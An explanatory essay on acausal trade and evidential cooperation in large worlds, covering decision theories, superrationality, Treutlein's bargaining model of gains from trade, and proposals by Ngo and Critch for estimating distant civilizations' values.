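# Modeling distant or merely possible civilizations for acausal trade and cooperation

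## How agents might cooperate without any contact

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who can neither communicate with nor affect each other. Two civilizations might be too far apart for any signal to pass between them, yet each might care about what happens where the other lives. For example, a civilization that dislikes suffering may dislike it everywhere. If each did something the other values, while giving up little itself, both could end up better off than if each had pursued only its own aims. Neither can make an offer or check that the other does its part. But some decision theories (theories of how a rational agent should choose) imply that such agents have reason to cooperate, provided each can work out what the other wants and how the other decides. The idea grew out of a long philosophical dispute about choices that give an agent evidence about something it cannot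 cause.

### Two copies of one program

The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one computer program, running in separate rooms with no link between them. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives payoffs for a version with psychological twins, and the same payoffs can be used for programs. Each copy cares only about its own payout.

| | Copy B cooperates | Copy B defects |
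|---|---|---|
| **Copy A cooperates** | A and B get $1,000,000 each | A gets $0, B gets $1,001,000 |
| **Copy A defects** | A gets $1,001,000, B gets $0 | A and B get $1,000 each |

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses based on what its act will cause. It can't affect what the copy in the other room does, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever that copy does, so it defects. The other copy is the same program, so it defects too, and both leave with $1,000.

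Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent picks the act with the highest expected payout, given that it does that act. If it cooperates, its copy certainly cooperates too, and it gets $1,000,000; if it defects, it gets $1,000, so it cooperates. If the other player is an imperfect copy that makes the same choice with probability *p*, whichever choice that is, cooperating is worth 1,000,000*p* and defecting is worth 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*). Cooperating then has the higher expected payout when *p* is above 0.5005. The threshold is this low because the extra $1,000 for defecting is small compared with the $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation. With payoffs of 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone, *p* has to be above 0.75.

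Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) also leads to cooperation, but by different reasoning. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best result. Both copies compute the same function, so if it returns "cooperate", both cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the copies to two calculators on opposite sides of the universe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, and the calculators may come from two species that discovered arithmetic independently. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of link subjunctive dependence.

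EDT and FDT can disagree about which correlations matter. In a standard puzzle, smoking is harmless, but a lesion both causes cancer and makes people enjoy smoking. On the usual reading an EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, since the lesion is not computing or predicting anyone's decision. (Defenders of EDT reply that the agent has already noticed its own craving, so that the act of smoking adds no further evidence.)

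FDT also has a gap, because it requires agents to imagine logical impossibilities. If a function returns "cooperate", it does so by logical necessity and could not have returned "defect". Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists, as does *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). The gap matters most for agents who are similar but not copies. For these, *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) stipulates that if two agents' decisions are 80% correlated, an agent considering cooperation gives its opponent a 0.8 chance of cooperating too. If defecting likewise gives a 0.8 chance that the opponent defects, the payoffs in the table make cooperating worth $800,000 and defecting $201,000. But FDT does not yet provide a way to calculate the correlation.

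Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which the *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. Dai models the agent as an algorithm S that receives an input X containing all its memories and sense data. The agent also has a list of programs, each a possible description of the whole world. It finds every place where these programs run S on X, works out how each world would unfold for each possible output, and returns the output with the highest expected utility across the list. In the twin case, the world-program runs S twice on the same input, so S returns "cooperate".

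Dai's UDT is unusual because the agent never uses X to set the probability of the other worlds to zero. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. When the coin lands tails, an agent who considers only the tails world keeps its $100. An updateless agent pays, even though the heads world never happened as far as it can tell, because before the toss the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

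### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, argued that agents who are not exact copies could also cooperate without contact if they are all rational, an idea he called superrationality. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a simplified version of his game. Twenty people receive the same letter and must answer C or D without conferring. Each C adds $2 to everyone else's payout, and each D adds $5 to one's own. If all answer C, each gets $38; if all answer D, each gets $5; a lone defector among cooperators gets $43. Hofstadter argued that participants reason their way to an answer more than they choose one, just as schoolchildren work out the value of 507 divided by 13. If sound reasoning leads one participant to C, he argued, it will lead all of them to C.

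When Hofstadter tried a prisoner's dilemma on twenty friends, fourteen defected and six cooperated. Several of the six cooperated for reasons other than superrationality. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Oesterheld takes this as anecdotal evidence that people seldom reason superrationally, but he also cites experimental results that point weakly the other way. Players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma defected 97% of the time when they knew that the other player had defected and 84% of the time when they knew that the other had cooperated, but only 63% of the time when they knew nothing. People who treat their own choice as evidence about the other player would behave like this, though the standard explanation is that people are irrational. Neither result bears much on Hofstadter's claim that people who reason alike should cooperate,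 but his game suggests that his friends may have reasoned less alike than he hoped.

Learning what the other players will do can also remove the correlation between their choices and one's own. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker with a nearly perfect record of predictions who tells each player, before the player sends a letter, that 18 of the other 19 will defect. A player's own choice then gives almost no further evidence about the others, so an evidential reasoner defects. The others have heard much the same news and defect for the same reason. A player who had committed to cooperating beforehand, or who decides updatelessly, would not be led to defect in this way. This complicates plans to cooperate by modeling a partner, because under EDT without updatelessness, a model good enough to reveal the partner's choice could remove the reason to cooperate.

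### Correlation and trade

Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little on Earth. People usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide, and they mostly deal with one another repeatedly, so tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation. His 2017 paper therefore considers a universe with very many civilizations that cannot reach one another. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) sets out two premises. The first is that some of these civilizations probably have members who think very much as humans do, so human choices are evidence about theirs. The second is that some of those agents want different things, which makes gains from cooperation possible.

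Suppose an agent cares only about reducing suffering but lives in a world where little remains. It can reduce suffering a bit further, worth 1 unit by its own values, or build a flourishing society worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who also care about art, science and happiness. Far away, another agent cares mostly about art and lives in a world full of interesting things and neglected misery. It could easily relieve that misery. If the two agents reason alike, the first agent's decision to help is evidence that the second will help too. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality, and it later became known as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Much of the early work was done at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and its predecessor, the Foundational Research Institute, but CLR's *Overview* of ECL now includes the notice that "ECL is not currently one of our research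 priorities."

In ECL, an agent reasons "if I do this, agents like me probably do it too", so the argument depends entirely on similarity. Acausal trade proper instead relies on the reasoning "I do this for you if you do that for me", which requires each agent to predict the other and make its own action depend on the prediction. The agents can be completely different as long as each has a good enough model of the other. The usual example is two programs that can read each other's source code. The difficulty is that to predict what B does, A must predict what B expects A to do, and so on without end, unless something stops the loop.

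Oesterheld suggests that superrationality can be seen as the special case of acausal trade in which the agents already know that their decisions correlate, so they don't need to model each other explicitly. He therefore recommends superrationality to humans, while most discussion of acausal trade concerns superintelligent AIs. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, an online FAQ, treats the two as separate mechanisms, which require different amounts of modeling.

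### Large worlds and merely possible civilizations

Writers on the subject use "multiverse" loosely for any world big enough to hold many civilizations that can never interact. The least exotic version is a single, spatially infinite universe. Oesterheld quotes the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called this the simplest and most popular cosmological model then available. Cyclic cosmologies, in which the universe repeatedly expands and collapses, would separate civilizations in time. In the theory of eternal inflation, there are many universes with different physical constants.

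A second kind of large world comes from quantum mechanics. In Everett's many-worlds interpretation, the universe keeps splitting into branches that no longer affect each other, and many of them contain near-copies of the same people. Oesterheld cites tentative polls in which 10% to 50% of physicists accepted this interpretation.

The broadest version is Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Dai proposes it as the default setting for a general decision theory, partly because nobody can rule it out, and partly because an agent might care directly about what happens in a mathematical structure, whether or not it exists "physically". But if everything possible happens somewhere whatever anyone does, no action seems better than another. An agent needs a measure of how much each structure counts before its choices can make a difference.

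An agent does not need to be certain about any of these pictures. Oesterheld points out that an agent who gives a large world a 50% chance has far more at stake if the world is large, because its choice then correlates with so many others. But this argument depends on the agent's values. An agent who cares about average welfare has more influence in a small universe and could reasonably draw the opposite conclusion.

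On the spatial picture, a civilization in a distant galaxy is as real as any on Earth but out of reach. A merely possible civilization is one that could exist but may exist nowhere. For an evidential cooperator, the difference is mostly a matter of probability. A partner that does not exist cannot reciprocate, so the agent discounts the expected gain by the chance that its partner does not exist. An updateless agent pays $100 when a coin lands tails because of what it would have gained had the coin landed heads. By the same reasoning, it may honor a bargain with a civilization that probably does not exist given its evidence, provided it gave that civilization enough weight before seeing the evidence. On the Level IV picture, the distinction almost disappears because every consistently describable civilization exists somewhere.

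### The causalist's objection

None of this persuades causal decision theorists, who reject the premise that a choice can count in favor of an outcome it does not cause. The dispute usually centers on Newcomb's problem, which David Lewis showed to have the same structure as the twin dilemma. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would leave behind a second box containing $1,000. Causalists take both boxes. *On Functional Decision Theory* states their position plainly for the variant with transparent boxes, arguing that taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with a million. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers took both boxes and 20% took one, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

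The usual reply to causalists is to ask why they are not rich if they are so rational. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a theory whose followers predictably do better needs no further defense. They also argue that a causal agent who saw Newcomb's problem coming would bind itself in advance to take one box. But Oesterheld notes that a causal agent gains from binding itself only if the prediction or copy will be made from its future self. Aliens who already exist elsewhere are not copies of the agent's future self, so precommitment gives it no reason to cooperate with them, though future quantum branches may be an exception.

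The FAQ describes a more relevant case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. An agent must choose between two bets on the proposition that the past caused it to take Bet 2. Bet 1 pays $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false; Bet 2 pays $1 if true and loses $10 if false. Bet 1 is better either way, and no one can change the past, so on Ahmed's account a causal agent takes Bet 1. But everyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1, and everyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. Some causal decision theorists doubt that this is a genuine decision problem.

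No experiment will settle the dispute between EDT and causal decision theory. If an agent cooperates with its exact copy and collects the million, the causalist will answer that the copy was going to cooperate anyway and that defecting would have paid $1,000 more. MacAskill and colleagues argue for acting on EDT even without being convinced of it. If EDT is right, the stakes of each choice include all the correlated choices elsewhere, so even a modest credence in EDT can dominate the decision. The FAQ endorses this argument for people who are honestly uncertain, but expresses unease about applying it to anyone who finds EDT absurd.

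Causal decision theorists are also unsuitable partners. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) points out that cooperating with one across a causal gap would be foolish, since it would not return the favor. An agent that hopes to cooperate must therefore know how its partner makes decisions as well as what its partner wants. It cannot ask, so it must infer both from what it knows about how minds and civilizations arise. The result is a model of the partner, which might be anything from a short argument to a running simulation.

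## What one side must know about the other to gain from a trade

Before a civilization gives anything up for partners it will never meet, it needs some reason to expect a net gain. Whether it gains depends on how common the partners are, what they want and what they can do for others. Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* puts these factors into a game-theoretic model. The model is meant for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), but the same factors matter in acausal trade, where each side also gives something up at home for a benefit elsewhere.

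### Types and beliefs

The model has *n* players, each a universe, or a remote part of one, that holds a single civilization. Every civilization has a type, which covers its values and its circumstances, including what it could do for the values of other types. Each type is drawn from a probability distribution that every civilization knows. A civilization observes only its own type, *t*, and uses it to calculate the probability *p*(*t′*|*t*) that any other given player has type *t′*. Its own type can be evidence about the others. For example, a civilization that loves art has some reason to think that the conditions that produce art lovers are common.

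Treutlein makes two simplifying assumptions. The first, additive separability, is that the total value a civilization sees in the world is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player. This holds for a civilization that adds up welfare everywhere, but not for one that cares about average welfare across the multiverse or wants only a limited total amount of some good. The second, anonymity, is that only types matter, because nobody can tell one distant universe from another.

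Write *u*(*t′*→*t*) for what a civilization of type *t′* contributes, through its choice of action, to the values of type *t*. The expected utility of a civilization of type *t* is then

EU(*t*) = *u*(*t*→*t*) + (*n* − 1) × Σ *p*(*t′*|*t*) × *u*(*t′*→*t*),

where the sum runs over all types, including *t* itself. The first term is what the civilization does for its own values at home, and the second is what it expects from everyone else. When *n* is very large the second term swamps the first. So a civilization's own sacrifice hardly matters in itself. It matters because all the other civilizations of the same type make the same sacrifice.

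### When a deal pays

Suppose each type has a default action, which it takes if there is no deal, and that a deal asks each type to do something else. A civilization of type *t* gains if its expected utility is higher under the deal than by default. Subtract one from the other, drop the first term because *n* is large, and the condition becomes

Σ *p*(*t′*|*t*) × [*u*(*t′*→*t*) under the deal − *u*(*t′*→*t*) by default] > *p*(*t*|*t*) × [*u*(*t*→*t*) by default − *u*(*t*→*t*) under the deal],

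where the sum now leaves out type *t*. On the left is the benefit from other types changing what they do, and on the right is the loss from one's own type changing what it does. (The summary of Treutlein's paper prints the difference on the left the wrong way round. The signs here follow from the formula for expected utility and agree with a corollary later in the paper.)

In Oesterheld's example of the suffering reducer, an agent gives up 1 unit by its own values to provide 100 units to others. If the others can do roughly the same for it, and the agent thinks any given civilization is of the other type with probability *q*, it gains from the trade when 100*q* > 1 − *q*. This holds when *q* is above 1/101, or about 1%.

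The only one of these quantities that a civilization can learn by studying itself is how much it would give up in the deal, judged by its own values. To estimate the probabilities, including that of its own type, it needs a theory of which kinds of civilization arise and how often. To calculate the bracket on the left, it must predict what its partner would do with the deal and without it. If the partner would have relieved suffering anyway for its own reasons, its agreement to do so adds nothing.

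The civilization must also check the condition from its partner's side, because the partner won't take part at a loss. This requires estimating *p*(*t*|*t′*), the partner's belief about how common the civilization's own type is, and how much the partner values what the civilization can offer. In the model, everyone starts from the same prior distribution, so anyone can easily calculate what another type believes. Treutlein calls the shared prior unrealistic, at least for humans, and is unsure how much of ECL would still hold without it.

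Some civilizations of the right type may not cooperate. One can account for this by multiplying each probability by the chance that a civilization of that type cooperates. If the chance is the same for all types, it cancels out. But a civilization may well be more confident that its own type will follow its reasoning than that other types will, which makes the deal less attractive.

A civilization's values can also rule it out as a partner. Oesterheld points out that nobody can benefit agents who don't care what happens in other parts of the multiverse. Other values hardly compete. The post *Acausal trade* gives the example of one agent that likes staples and another that likes green objects. Both can make green staples without giving up much. Even when values do compete, the first concessions usually give up little. A civilization that has put everything into its own goals has already taken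 its best opportunities, so the last resources it spends on itself achieve little.

### How quickly the gains shrink

Consider two types, each with one unit of resources to split between its own values and the other type's. Returns are square roots: an investment of *x* in either set of values produces √*x*. (If a civilization moves 1% of its resources to its partner's values, it loses 0.5% of its own output and produces a tenth of what the partner could get from the whole unit.) Each civilization thinks that any other given player has the other type with probability *q* and its own type with probability 1 − *q*. The situation is symmetric, so suppose both types give away the same share, *g*. Per player elsewhere, each civilization then expects

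(1 − *q*)√(1 − *g*) + *q*√*g*.

This is largest when √*g*/√(1 − *g*) = *q*/(1 − *q*), which gives

*g* = *q*²/((1 − *q*)² + *q*²).

At that share, the expected utility is √((1 − *q*)² + *q*²). Without a deal it is 1 − *q*, because only players of one's own type contribute.

If *q* is 0.5, each side gives half its resources to the other's values and gains about 41%. At *q* = 0.25, each side gives 10% and gains 5.4%. At *q* = 0.1, each gives about 1.2% and gains about 0.6%. Treutlein derives the same formulas from bargaining theory, but reports the share of a civilization's expected utility that comes from the other type. Under the best deal, that share equals the share of resources the civilization gives away.

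Stuart Armstrong described this pattern in 2017, in the same series as the green staples, and called it a "double decrease". In his version, *q* is the probability that the partner exists, and a side gives up *x*²/2 of its own utility to raise its partner's by *x*. Each side keeps giving until a further unit of help would take *q* units of its own utility. It therefore gives *q* units of help, gives up *q*²/2, expects *q* × *q* in return, and is left with a gain of *q*²/2. If *q* halves, the partner is half as likely to exist and also gives half as much, so the gain falls to a quarter. Having fewer partners reduces the gain less sharply. In Armstrong's setup, each additional partner that is certain to exist adds the same amount, so the total falls in proportion to their number, unless a single act can help several partners at once.

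Rarity reduces the gains from trade much less when both sides agree on which type is rare. In another of Treutlein's examples, also with square-root returns, both types believe that three quarters of civilizations are of type 1 and one quarter are of type 2. A bargain then raises type 1 from 0.75 to about 0.92 and type 2 from 0.25 to about 0.39. Type 1 gains about 23%, compared with 5.4% in the symmetric example, although it gives the other type a probability of 0.25 in both. It gains more here because type 2 also believes that type 1 is common, so type 2 expects a lot in return and is willing to spend about 85% of its resources on type 1's values. In the symmetric example, each side thinks the other is rare and spends less on the other's values.

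The best deal also depends on the shape of the returns. Suppose each civilization has *r* units of resources and gets a payoff equal to the logarithm of whatever anyone spends on its values. The best symmetric deal then gives the partner a share of *q*. When *q* is small, this is far more than in the square-root case. The table compares the gains, using the formulas in Treutlein's paper for the logarithmic cases.

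| Probability *q* of the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units | Logarithmic returns, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 0.25 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

With a billion units, the gain falls roughly in proportion to *q*, and trade stops only when *q* drops below one in a billion. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia", in which resources are so abundant that getting a deal at all matters far more than getting a larger share of it. With linear returns, however, the symmetric deal is worth nothing for any *q* below 0.5, and trade needs some other source of gain, such as one side being able to do with few resources what would take the other many. A civilization therefore has to estimate both what its partner wants and how quickly those wants become satisfied. It also has to limit the resources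 it uses for modeling, since it makes no sense to use more than the trade would gain it.

### Arriving at the same compromise

The symmetric example has an obvious fair deal. Real partners would differ in resources, population and what they find easy to do, and many deals could leave everyone better off. Since the parties can't negotiate, each must guess which deal the others will settle on.

Treutlein proves that, with additively separable values and smooth trade-offs, the parties waste some of the possible gains unless they all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Suppose one civilization gives up 1 unit of its own utility for every 2 it provides to its partner, while the partner gives up 1 for every 1 it provides. If the first gave up 1 more unit and the partner gave up 1.5 more in return, each would be half a unit better off. The waste disappears only when both exchange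 the first's utility for the partner's at the same rate, which means using the same weights.

The weights are hard to choose because utilities have no common unit. Oesterheld suggested rescaling the utilities to have equal variance across the possible outcomes, then adding them. Treutlein objects that this can leave a party worse off than with no deal. In his counterexample, the first player can give up 1 unit to provide 3 to the second. The second player has nothing to offer in return, because its default action is already best for both of them. Both utilities have the same variance, so the normalized sum is highest when the first player makes the sacrifice. Treutlein argues that a rational player, even an updateless one, would decline because it would still judge the deal by its prior beliefs.

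He therefore turns to bargaining theory, and in particular to the Nash bargaining solution, which is the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their default. Suppose Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice's returns are linear, so her utility is the total that the two spend on her. Bob's returns diminish, and he gets √(2*x*) from each party that spends *x* units on him. By default each spends everything on themselves, which gives Alice 10 and Bob about 3.2. Under the Nash solution each spends about 1.85 units on Bob and the rest on Alice, which gives Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8. Bob gains despite giving away most of his resources because the first units Alice spends on him are worth so much to him.

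The main alternative to the Nash solution is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Treutlein thinks it treats allies badly. Suppose two players with identical values split a surplus with a third player whose values differ. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half of the surplus to the shared values, while the Nash solution gives them two thirds.

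A distant civilization has to choose the same bargaining solution, whatever that solution's merits. Treutlein argues that the Nash solution could serve as a Schelling point. It follows from a few plausible axioms: nobody does worse than without a deal, nobody could gain more without someone else losing, names and units make no difference, and removing options that nobody would have chosen doesn't change the outcome. A model of haggling in which players take turns making offers also leads to the Nash solution as the risk of a breakdown approaches zero. He adds that Google Scholar lists more than ten times as many papers on it as on its rival, though he concedes that this may be because Nash is famous and his solution came first. The count is weak evidence about what aliens would find salient. The rule's simplicity is stronger evidence, but the parties also need to apply the rule to the same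 inputs. Treutlein's version for uncertain partners weights each type by its prior probability, so parties with different priors would arrive at different deals even if they all used Nash's rule.

Game theory alone doesn't narrow the choice of outcome much. Any outcome that every type likes at least as much as the default can be what Treutlein calls a dependency equilibrium, in which each party acts optimally given how it believes the others' actions depend on its own.

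### Defaults and breakaway groups

The Nash solution measures gains from a default, or disagreement point, and it is unclear what that should be when nobody is actually bargaining. The natural candidate is the outcome in which each party pursues only its own values at home. But parties to a real negotiation sometimes improve their position by threatening to do something worse. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players would get 3 each by default, but one can take an action that lowers the other's payoff by 6 and its own by only 1. If that threat becomes the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the threatener 4.75 and the victim 2.5 (on the original payoff scale), which is less than the 3 the victim would get with neither a threat nor a deal. Treutlein thinks that rational agents should probably refuse to give in to such threats, and that threats should matter even less in ECL, where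 nobody issues them. He leaves open which default is right.

Groups of civilizations can also do better by leaving others out. Suppose three players would get 3 each by default. Players 1 and 2 can help each other and player 3, but player 3 can do little for them. If 1 and 2 cooperate only with each other, they get 5 each. The Nash solution for all three gives 4.33 each to players 1 and 2 and 5.67 to player 3, so 1 and 2 would do better to break away. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same problem. An outcome of 5, 5 and 3 would be stable, because no group could improve on it for all its members.

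Sometimes no stable deal leaves everyone at least as well off as by default. In another example, the default payoffs are 5, 5 and 15. Players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by pursuing a goal they share, but player 3 then drops to 5 because it benefited from what they were doing before. No available outcome gives the three players 8, 8 and 15. Player 3 can't make the others stick to the default, so a bargain that guarantees it 15 is unstable. Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against using that default. He proves that, with additively separable values, a stable outcome always exists if each group expects outsiders to make efficient deals among themselves and avoid outright threats. He therefore suggests a new default, which is the best payoff a player can get alone when everyone else makes whichever of those deals is worst for it.

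A modeler therefore needs to study more than a single partner. The partner may abandon a deal if it could do better with a third party. Third parties can also make a deal possible. If one civilization can help a second, the second a third, and the third the first, all three can gain even though no two of them could trade directly.

### What a mistake costs

So far each side has known what the other wants. Suppose instead that, in the square-root example, each side's beliefs about the other's values are right with probability *c*, and that a gift based on wrong beliefs is worth nothing to the recipient. If both sides know this, they should weight the other's contribution by *cq* instead of *q*. At *q* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.5, each then gives 20% of its resources instead of 50%, and the gain drops from 41% to about 12%. Doubt about a partner's values thus also causes a double decrease.

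Overconfidence does more harm. If both sides give half their resources, as they would if they were certain, but are right only half the time, they gain about 6%. If they are right less than about 41% of the time, both do worse than with no deal, and if they are always wrong, each ends up 29% below its default. When *q* is 0.25, they give only 10%, so they lose at most about 5%.

The losses from errors about the terms of the deal are harder to estimate. Treutlein notes that the Nash solution changes only slightly when the options or the default change slightly, so two civilizations with nearly the same model should choose nearly the same deal. He doesn't know how much they would lose by using different bargaining solutions. Even agreement on the final payoffs may not be enough if several combinations of actions would produce them. For example, two players might both aim for a payoff of 1 each,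 but one picks an action that gives 2 to the first player and −1 to the second, while the other picks one that gives 0.5 to each. The second player's total is then −0.5, worse than its default of 0. Treutlein expects such cases to be rare, because they require both players to face exactly the same constant rate of exchange between their utilities.

Misjudging a partner's values can waste resources or even do harm. Suppose a suffering reducer builds a flourishing society for distant partners it believes value art and science. If they care about something else, it has wasted its resources, and if they want untouched wilderness, it has also made things worse by their standards. If the two sides reason alike, the builder's mistake is also some evidence that its partners are making a similar mistake about what it wants.

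## Estimating what unreachable civilizations value

A modeler has watched only one civilization develop, its own, and must use it to estimate what distant partners value. As the square-root example showed, the estimate can be useful without being very accurate, as long as both sides allow for errors. But the modeler still needs a method for making it.

The proposed methods differ mainly in how detailed their estimates are meant to be. Some estimate particular values from how species and cultures evolve. Others cover only what nearly every civilization would agree on, which is easier to guess but may leave less to trade.

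### Evolution, culture and selection

Oesterheld claims only that humans can get weak evidence about what superrational partners want. He looks for it mainly in evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution. Human drives evolved because they helped human ancestors survive and raise young, so a species that faced similar pressures elsewhere probably has some similar drives. Culture then reshapes those drives, and customs that help a society hold together or spread are more likely to be passed on.

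A modeler has to estimate its partners' values rather than assume they match its own, since trade depends on the partners wanting different things. The partners who matter are those who think about distant agents at all, and they may be an unusual minority of their species, as such people are among humans, so knowing what a typical alien wants is not enough. They may also want different things for places they will never visit than they want at home. For example, a species might crave status without wanting more status-seeking in another galaxy. Oesterheld also asks whether to serve all of a partner's preferences or only its moral ones, and how far to correct them for the partner's biases.

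These methods work best for aliens who resemble humans, and it is unclear how many do. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that human cognition is a recent product of one evolutionary line and that evolution shows no general tendency toward it. Octopuses also have dexterous limbs, but they never developed anything like human technology. If intelligence arises in very different ways, aliens may not have faced pressures like those that produced parental love or tribal loyalty in humans.

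Selection among civilizations might be a better guide, since it acts on any civilization that can spread through space. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argue that it favors expansion. Even if most of a civilization opposes settling other star systems, a splinter group can launch its own mission once doing so takes few enough resources. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum doubt that exponential growth can last, because energy and materials are limited and coordination across light-years is difficult. Even if Armstrong and Sandberg are right, expansion is mostly a means to other goals. One civilization might expand to make art and another to prevent suffering, and a trading partner needs to know which of these goals a civilization has.

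Oesterheld's advice fits the weakness of the evidence. He recommends that humans promote moral pluralism and moral reflection for now, and make sure that their descendants take up superrational cooperation, because they will be smarter and better at finding out how to benefit others.

### Psychohistory

The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes what such descendants might do in *A sketch of acausal trade in practice*. He imagines a humanity that has settled many galaxies, can make commitments as a whole and has accepted some version of superrationality. It would build a science of how civilizations develop, especially which values and forms of government they end up with. Ngo calls this psychohistory, after the science in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, calls a very similar study metacosmology.

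Such a science may not be possible, since civilizations could become harder to understand as fast as their scientists become cleverer. Ngo points out that a few principles explain a great deal in fields such as evolution and economics, which both study complex interactions between many agents. He also thinks large civilizations may be modular. If events in one galaxy hardly affect the next, a theory of one galaxy would explain much of the civilization. In the extreme case, a single training run fixes the values of an AI that then spreads everywhere, and a theorist only has to understand that run.

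The theory would have to start from one case, human history. Ngo proposes to test it on simulated histories, and on real aliens if humans ever meet any. He expects such theories to cover human-like species first, then other species on Earth-like planets, then species on very different planets under similar physics, and finally species under any laws of physics.

A simulated history follows from its programmers' assumptions about biology and society. It can show that a theory conflicts with those assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold on other planets. A simulation that starts from chemistry and lets life evolve would assume little beyond physics, but it would require vastly more computation than one that starts with tribes of human-like people.

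Even with a theory, the civilization couldn't model its partners one at a time, because there are too many. Ngo suggests sorting them into clusters by what they value and by whether they are able and willing to cooperate. To simplify setting the terms of the deal, he suggests that if only a few bargaining solutions have good theoretical properties, the civilization can work out what each requires of it, then divide its efforts according to how many partners it expects to favor each one. If that is still too hard to compute, it could settle for particular deals between clusters. For example, individualistic civilizations might become somewhat more collectivist in exchange for the nearest collectivist cluster becoming more individualist.

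In Ngo's toy example, every civilization ends up as one of two kinds. The first puts happiness first, and many of its people live in virtual worlds they believe are real. The second puts truth first, and many of its people lead unhappy, ascetic lives trying to understand the world. The first kind could let its people understand their situation without making them much less happy, and it would gain a lot if the second cared about happiness too.

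Treutlein's square-root model gives a rough idea of how much it helps to know which clusters of values exist. If there are four equally common clusters and each spends a quarter of its resources on each set of values, everyone gains 100%. If each cluster could identify only one of the other three, and they paired off, the gain would fall to 41%, the same as with two types.

Partners also need to identify roughly the same clusters. Ngo therefore expects the clusters that benefit most to be robust attractors (outcomes that civilizations reach from many starting points) under a theory simple enough for others to discover. He infers that many civilizations will try to make themselves easy to predict. Partners must also give each cluster a similar weight. Quantum mechanics supplies weights for its own branches, but comparing different kinds of multiverse may require arbitrary choices. Ngo thinks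 this is tolerable as long as different civilizations make similar choices.

The partners that are easiest to model may have little to offer. Ngo imagines a human civilization whose Industrial Revolution happened in China and that wants others to preserve and act on Confucian teachings. A modeler could predict what it wants in some detail. But traditional Chinese values already have considerable influence in the actual world, so their supporters have probably made the easiest improvements. Civilizations under different laws of physics might want something new, but a modeler can make only hazy guesses about them. Ngo expects the best partners to lie in between, and most trades to concern broad values such as reducing suffering, pursuing knowledge or preserving a civilization's heritage. He credits Carl Shulman with one possible exception. Civilizations in universes with enormous or infinite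 computing power might offer a lot to those in poorer universes in return for satisfying their more idiosyncratic preferences.

### What nearly everyone would accept

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a civilization should work out what the "acausal economy" as a whole values and produce that, rather than concentrate on particular partners, because many partners will then reward it at once. He thinks it can do this by reasoning, which takes much less computation than simulating anyone. Civilizations could also agree on norms this way, and each would have some influence over them, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade. Critch considers moral philosophy the closest humans have come to this kind of reasoning.

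Critch's main candidates for widely acceptable norms are norms about boundaries. A boundary is a rough causal separation between regions, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Critch expects these norms to be widely acceptable because moral beings need boundaries to exist and function. On a cosmic scale, a civilization that respected boundaries would not visit Earth without human consent or fill another civilization's surroundings with copies of itself.

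Wei Dai asked why the outcome should be a set of norms, when each civilization might instead work out its ultimate values, write them as a utility function and merge it with everyone else's. Critch replied that merging itself requires boundary norms. The parties have to choose a method, such as adding utilities or multiplying them as in Nash bargaining, and guard against any civilization that exaggerates its preferences to get a larger share. They must also check that no group would do better by merging among themselves against the rest.

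In principle, game theory supports Dai's picture, since a merged utility function can be exactly the weighted sum that Treutlein's efficient deals require. But to calculate that sum, a civilization has to know what everyone wants, how common each type is and which weights to use. Following a shared norm takes much less knowledge, though it may also bring smaller gains, because many partners might have followed the norm anyway.

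### Schelling goodness

Critch's 2026 essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* offers a procedure for finding such norms. It begins with two people who must meet in Paris the next day but haven't agreed on a time or place, and who both know that the city's phones and internet are down. Critch expects most readers to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. He then adds ten random strangers, all trying to go wherever the largest number will go, and argues that this should make everyone more confident. Individual quirks matter less in a larger group, and people who are more confident are more willing to go, which gives the others more reason to go too.

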